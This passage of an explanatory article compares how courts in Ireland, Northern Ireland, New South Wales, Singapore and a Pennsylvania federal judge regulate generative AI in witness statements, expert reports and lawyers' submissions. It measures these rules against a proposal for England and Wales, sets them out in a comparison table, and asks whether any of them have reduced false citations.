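Everyone should also be able to explain their use of AI if the court asks, which in practice means keeping some record of it. If a court order or undertaking restricts how information can be used, they should not put it into a generative AI tool that might spread it further.

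#### The Irish declarations

A witness in Ireland must declare near the start of a statement that generative AI has not generated its substantive content, even by rephrasing the evidence, and that the statement reflects their own knowledge, recollection and evidence. The part about AI follows, almost word for word, the declaration that the CJC's working group proposed for lawyers in February and had abandoned by October.

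A witness who uses an AI tool to smooth a clumsy sentence without changing its meaning would have a problem in Ireland, but perhaps not in England. Ireland does allow spell-checking and formatting. The position reverses for a witness who discussed an accident with a chatbot a week before seeing a solicitor. That witness could probably sign the statement in Ireland, because AI did not generate any of it, but might not be able to in England, because AI may well have "influenced" it.

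The Irish question is easier for a witness to answer, because people generally know whether they had a chatbot reword something but often do not know what has influenced their memory. That advantage probably outweighs the gap the question leaves, which the rules on coaching partly fill. The ban on harmless rephrasing is harder to defend, particularly for witnesses who write poorly.

The Dublin Solicitors Bar Association's notice *New High Court Practice Direction HC142* (2026) advises Irish solicitors to finish an affidavit (a sworn written statement) completely before the witness swears it, since a later change could mean swearing it again. According to the notice, the declaration is necessary in all future High Court affidavits and witness statements unless the court directs otherwise. On that reading, it also covers a solicitor's own affidavit, which avoids the gap left by the CJC's exemption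 for most statements that lawyers sign.

Irish experts make a similar declaration and, if they have used generative AI, must state the nature and extent of that use. Every report should therefore mention AI, whether or not the expert used it. The English press accounts leave this point unclear.

The Irish rules, however, apply only to generative AI, which the Supreme Court of Ireland defines as AI that can create new content, such as text, images, audio or video. A program that measures a tumour on a scan, or sorts a company's payments into business and personal spending, might fall outside that definition even when an expert's whole opinion depends on the program's output. The reported English wording refers simply to AI, which suits expert evidence better.

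### New South Wales and SC Gen 23

New South Wales has the strictest of the three sets of rules. Its Supreme Court released a draft of Practice Note SC Gen 23 on 22 November 2024, consulted lawyers and issued a revised version on 28 January 2025, which took effect on 3 February, according to the NSW Government Gazette's *Supreme Court Practice Note SC Gen 23* (2025). The court opened a review of the practice note in November 2025, in a statement available as the NSW Bar Association's *Use of Generative AI* (2025). The practice note was still in force on 9 June 2026, when the UNSW Centre for the Future of the Legal Profession's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) listed it as "currently under review".

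Several other courts in the state use the same text. The Local Court of New South Wales' *Practice Note* (2025) adopted it from January 2026 "as it may from time to time be amended", so any changes from the review will apply there automatically.

Under SC Gen 23, AI must not generate the content of an affidavit or witness statement, and the document must state that it did not. The Civil Justice Council's interim report explains that in exceptional cases a party can ask permission to use AI for an annex or exhibit, but must give the court detailed information about the proposed use.

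The rule for written submissions is more relaxed. An author who has used AI must confirm in the document that every authority and reference exists, is accurate and is relevant to the case. The Bar Council's fallback proposal in England follows this model. The rule's weakness is that it applies only to people who know they have used AI. The barrister in *Ayinde*, who denied using it, would presumably have left the confirmation out. The better starting point is a rule about references, whatever software produced them. Queensland has a practice direction on references, called *Accuracy of References in Submissions*.

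The rules for experts differ most from England's. The November 2024 draft barred experts from using AI to generate the content of their reports without the court's permission, Mondaq (2024) reported, and the CJC's summary of the later version still lists expert reports among the restricted documents. The forensic accountant with 60,000 payments to sort might therefore have to ask the court for permission before starting work.

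The CJC's working group rejected requiring permission to use AI in lawyers' documents because the applications would have overwhelmed the courts. That objection is weaker for experts. A party in England already needs permission to rely on an expert, so it could mention any planned use of AI in the same application, and the judge could require the expert to keep the prompts and test the results. But experts often don't know at that stage which tools they will need. A declaration afterwards is more flexible, and if experts tell their solicitors early, as Smith advises, that achieves some of the same benefit without a hearing.

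The Supreme Court of New South Wales (2025) announced that amendments to the state's civil procedure rules, reflecting parts of its practice note, would begin on the same day as the note. The English committee may also need to amend rules, as well as issue a practice direction, if it wants to protect experts' conversations with chatbots.

Chief Justice Bell has defended the strict approach. In December 2024, Lawyers Weekly's *Not a substitute* reported his view that the prohibited uses should remain prohibited even on systems law firms had built for themselves. It also reported that offenders could be held in contempt and have their material thrown out. He later called the court's approach "more cautious" than others and said he was "unapologetic", but accepted that better technology might address some of his concerns, according to Lawyers Weekly's *Chief Justice not ready to scrap restrictive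 Gen AI rule*. By then, lawyers could put certain material into a closed system if they met the court's conditions.

### Singapore and Pennsylvania

The CJC's interim report described rules at both ends of the range, as they stood in February 2026. Singapore's guide allows court users to prepare documents with AI and emphasises accuracy. They don't have to make a declaration at the outset, but the court may ask them to declare that any use of AI followed the guide.

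Judge José Arteaga, a federal magistrate judge in Pennsylvania, asks for far more. Under his order of May 2025, any lawyer or litigant in person who uses generative AI to prepare a document must say so, identify exactly which parts it generated, name the tool and explain how they used it. They must also certify that they have verified every citation. The certification would do most to prevent false citations, while the disclosures would mostly help a judge who has already found one.

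The order applies only to Arteaga's own cases, so lawyers who appear before several American judges may have to follow several different rules. *Bovale* prevents this in England and Wales.

### The rules compared

The table covers only specific rules on AI. A dash means the CJC's summary of the Singapore guide or the Pennsylvania order describes no separate rule on the point.

| | England and Wales (proposal) | Northern Ireland | Ireland | New South Wales | Singapore | Judge Arteaga |
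|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lawyers' documents | Existing duties; no declaration | Human verification | Human verification; declaration if the court directs | Submissions made with AI must confirm that the citations are sound | Accuracy; declaration if the court asks | Declare AI use and certify citations |
| Witnesses | Declare that AI did not generate or influence the content | Declaration | Declare that AI did not generate or rephrase the evidence | No AI-generated content, and a statement confirming this | — | — |
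| Experts | Declare AI that generated or influenced the content | Declaration | Declaration, with nature and extent of any use | Restricted; permission needed under the 2024 draft | — | — |
| Litigants in person | Left for further work | Same duties as lawyers | Same duties of accuracy and candour | Covered as parties | Covered as court users | Same duties as lawyers |
| Naming the tool | Only experts, exceptionally | No general duty | No general duty | Details needed when asking permission | No general duty | Always |
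| Permission to use AI | No | No | No | For some evidence | No | No |
| Sanctions | Guidance on existing ones | Rejected documents, excluded evidence, costs, referral to a regulator | Costs, disregarded documents, striking out, referral to a regulator | Rejected material, possible contempt | — | Financial penalties, referral to the state bar, others |

Of the jurisdictions in the table, only England and Wales has left litigants in person for later. The others included them, but only Ireland provides guidance that an ordinary person could easily use. The working group's caution has some merit, since Keers's criticism shows what can go wrong when everyone has the same duties. But Ireland's combination of one set of duties for everyone and a plain guide seems good enough to adopt while the CJC does its further work.

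The English proposal for lawyers' documents is broadly in line with the rules in these three jurisdictions. Neither Northern Ireland nor Ireland requires a routine declaration, and New South Wales asks lawyers to confirm the citations in submissions. Northern Ireland and Ireland also impose an express duty to check, which the English practice direction could include without reopening the argument about declarations.

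### Have any of these rules worked?

None of these courts seems to have published evidence on whether its rules have reduced false citations or protected witnesses' evidence. Northern Ireland's direction has not yet taken effect, and HC 142 has been in force for only three months. New South Wales has the longest record, at 22 months.

Neilson (2026), in *Blame the chatbot*, reported in August that the misuse of generative AI had become a fixture of Australia's courtrooms and of lawyers' disciplinary investigations. Rules have not ended the problem, but the report does not show that they have failed. Neilson was writing about Australia as a whole, where rules differ between courts, and people's use of AI has grown so quickly that there might have been many more cases without the rules.

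Researchers could compare the effects of the states' different rules by taking random samples of written submissions from New South Wales and Victoria, from before and after February 2025, and looking up every citation. Counting reported cases of false citations would be much less reliable, because a strict rule may encourage judges and opponents to look harder for them and so make the problem appear worse.

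Witness statements are harder to study because an outsider cannot tell whether a declaration is true. The court in New South Wales could at least count how often people have asked permission to use AI, how often judges have granted it and how many statements they have rejected. Its review is already open, so it may have some of these figures, and the English rule committee could ask for them before finalising its own text.
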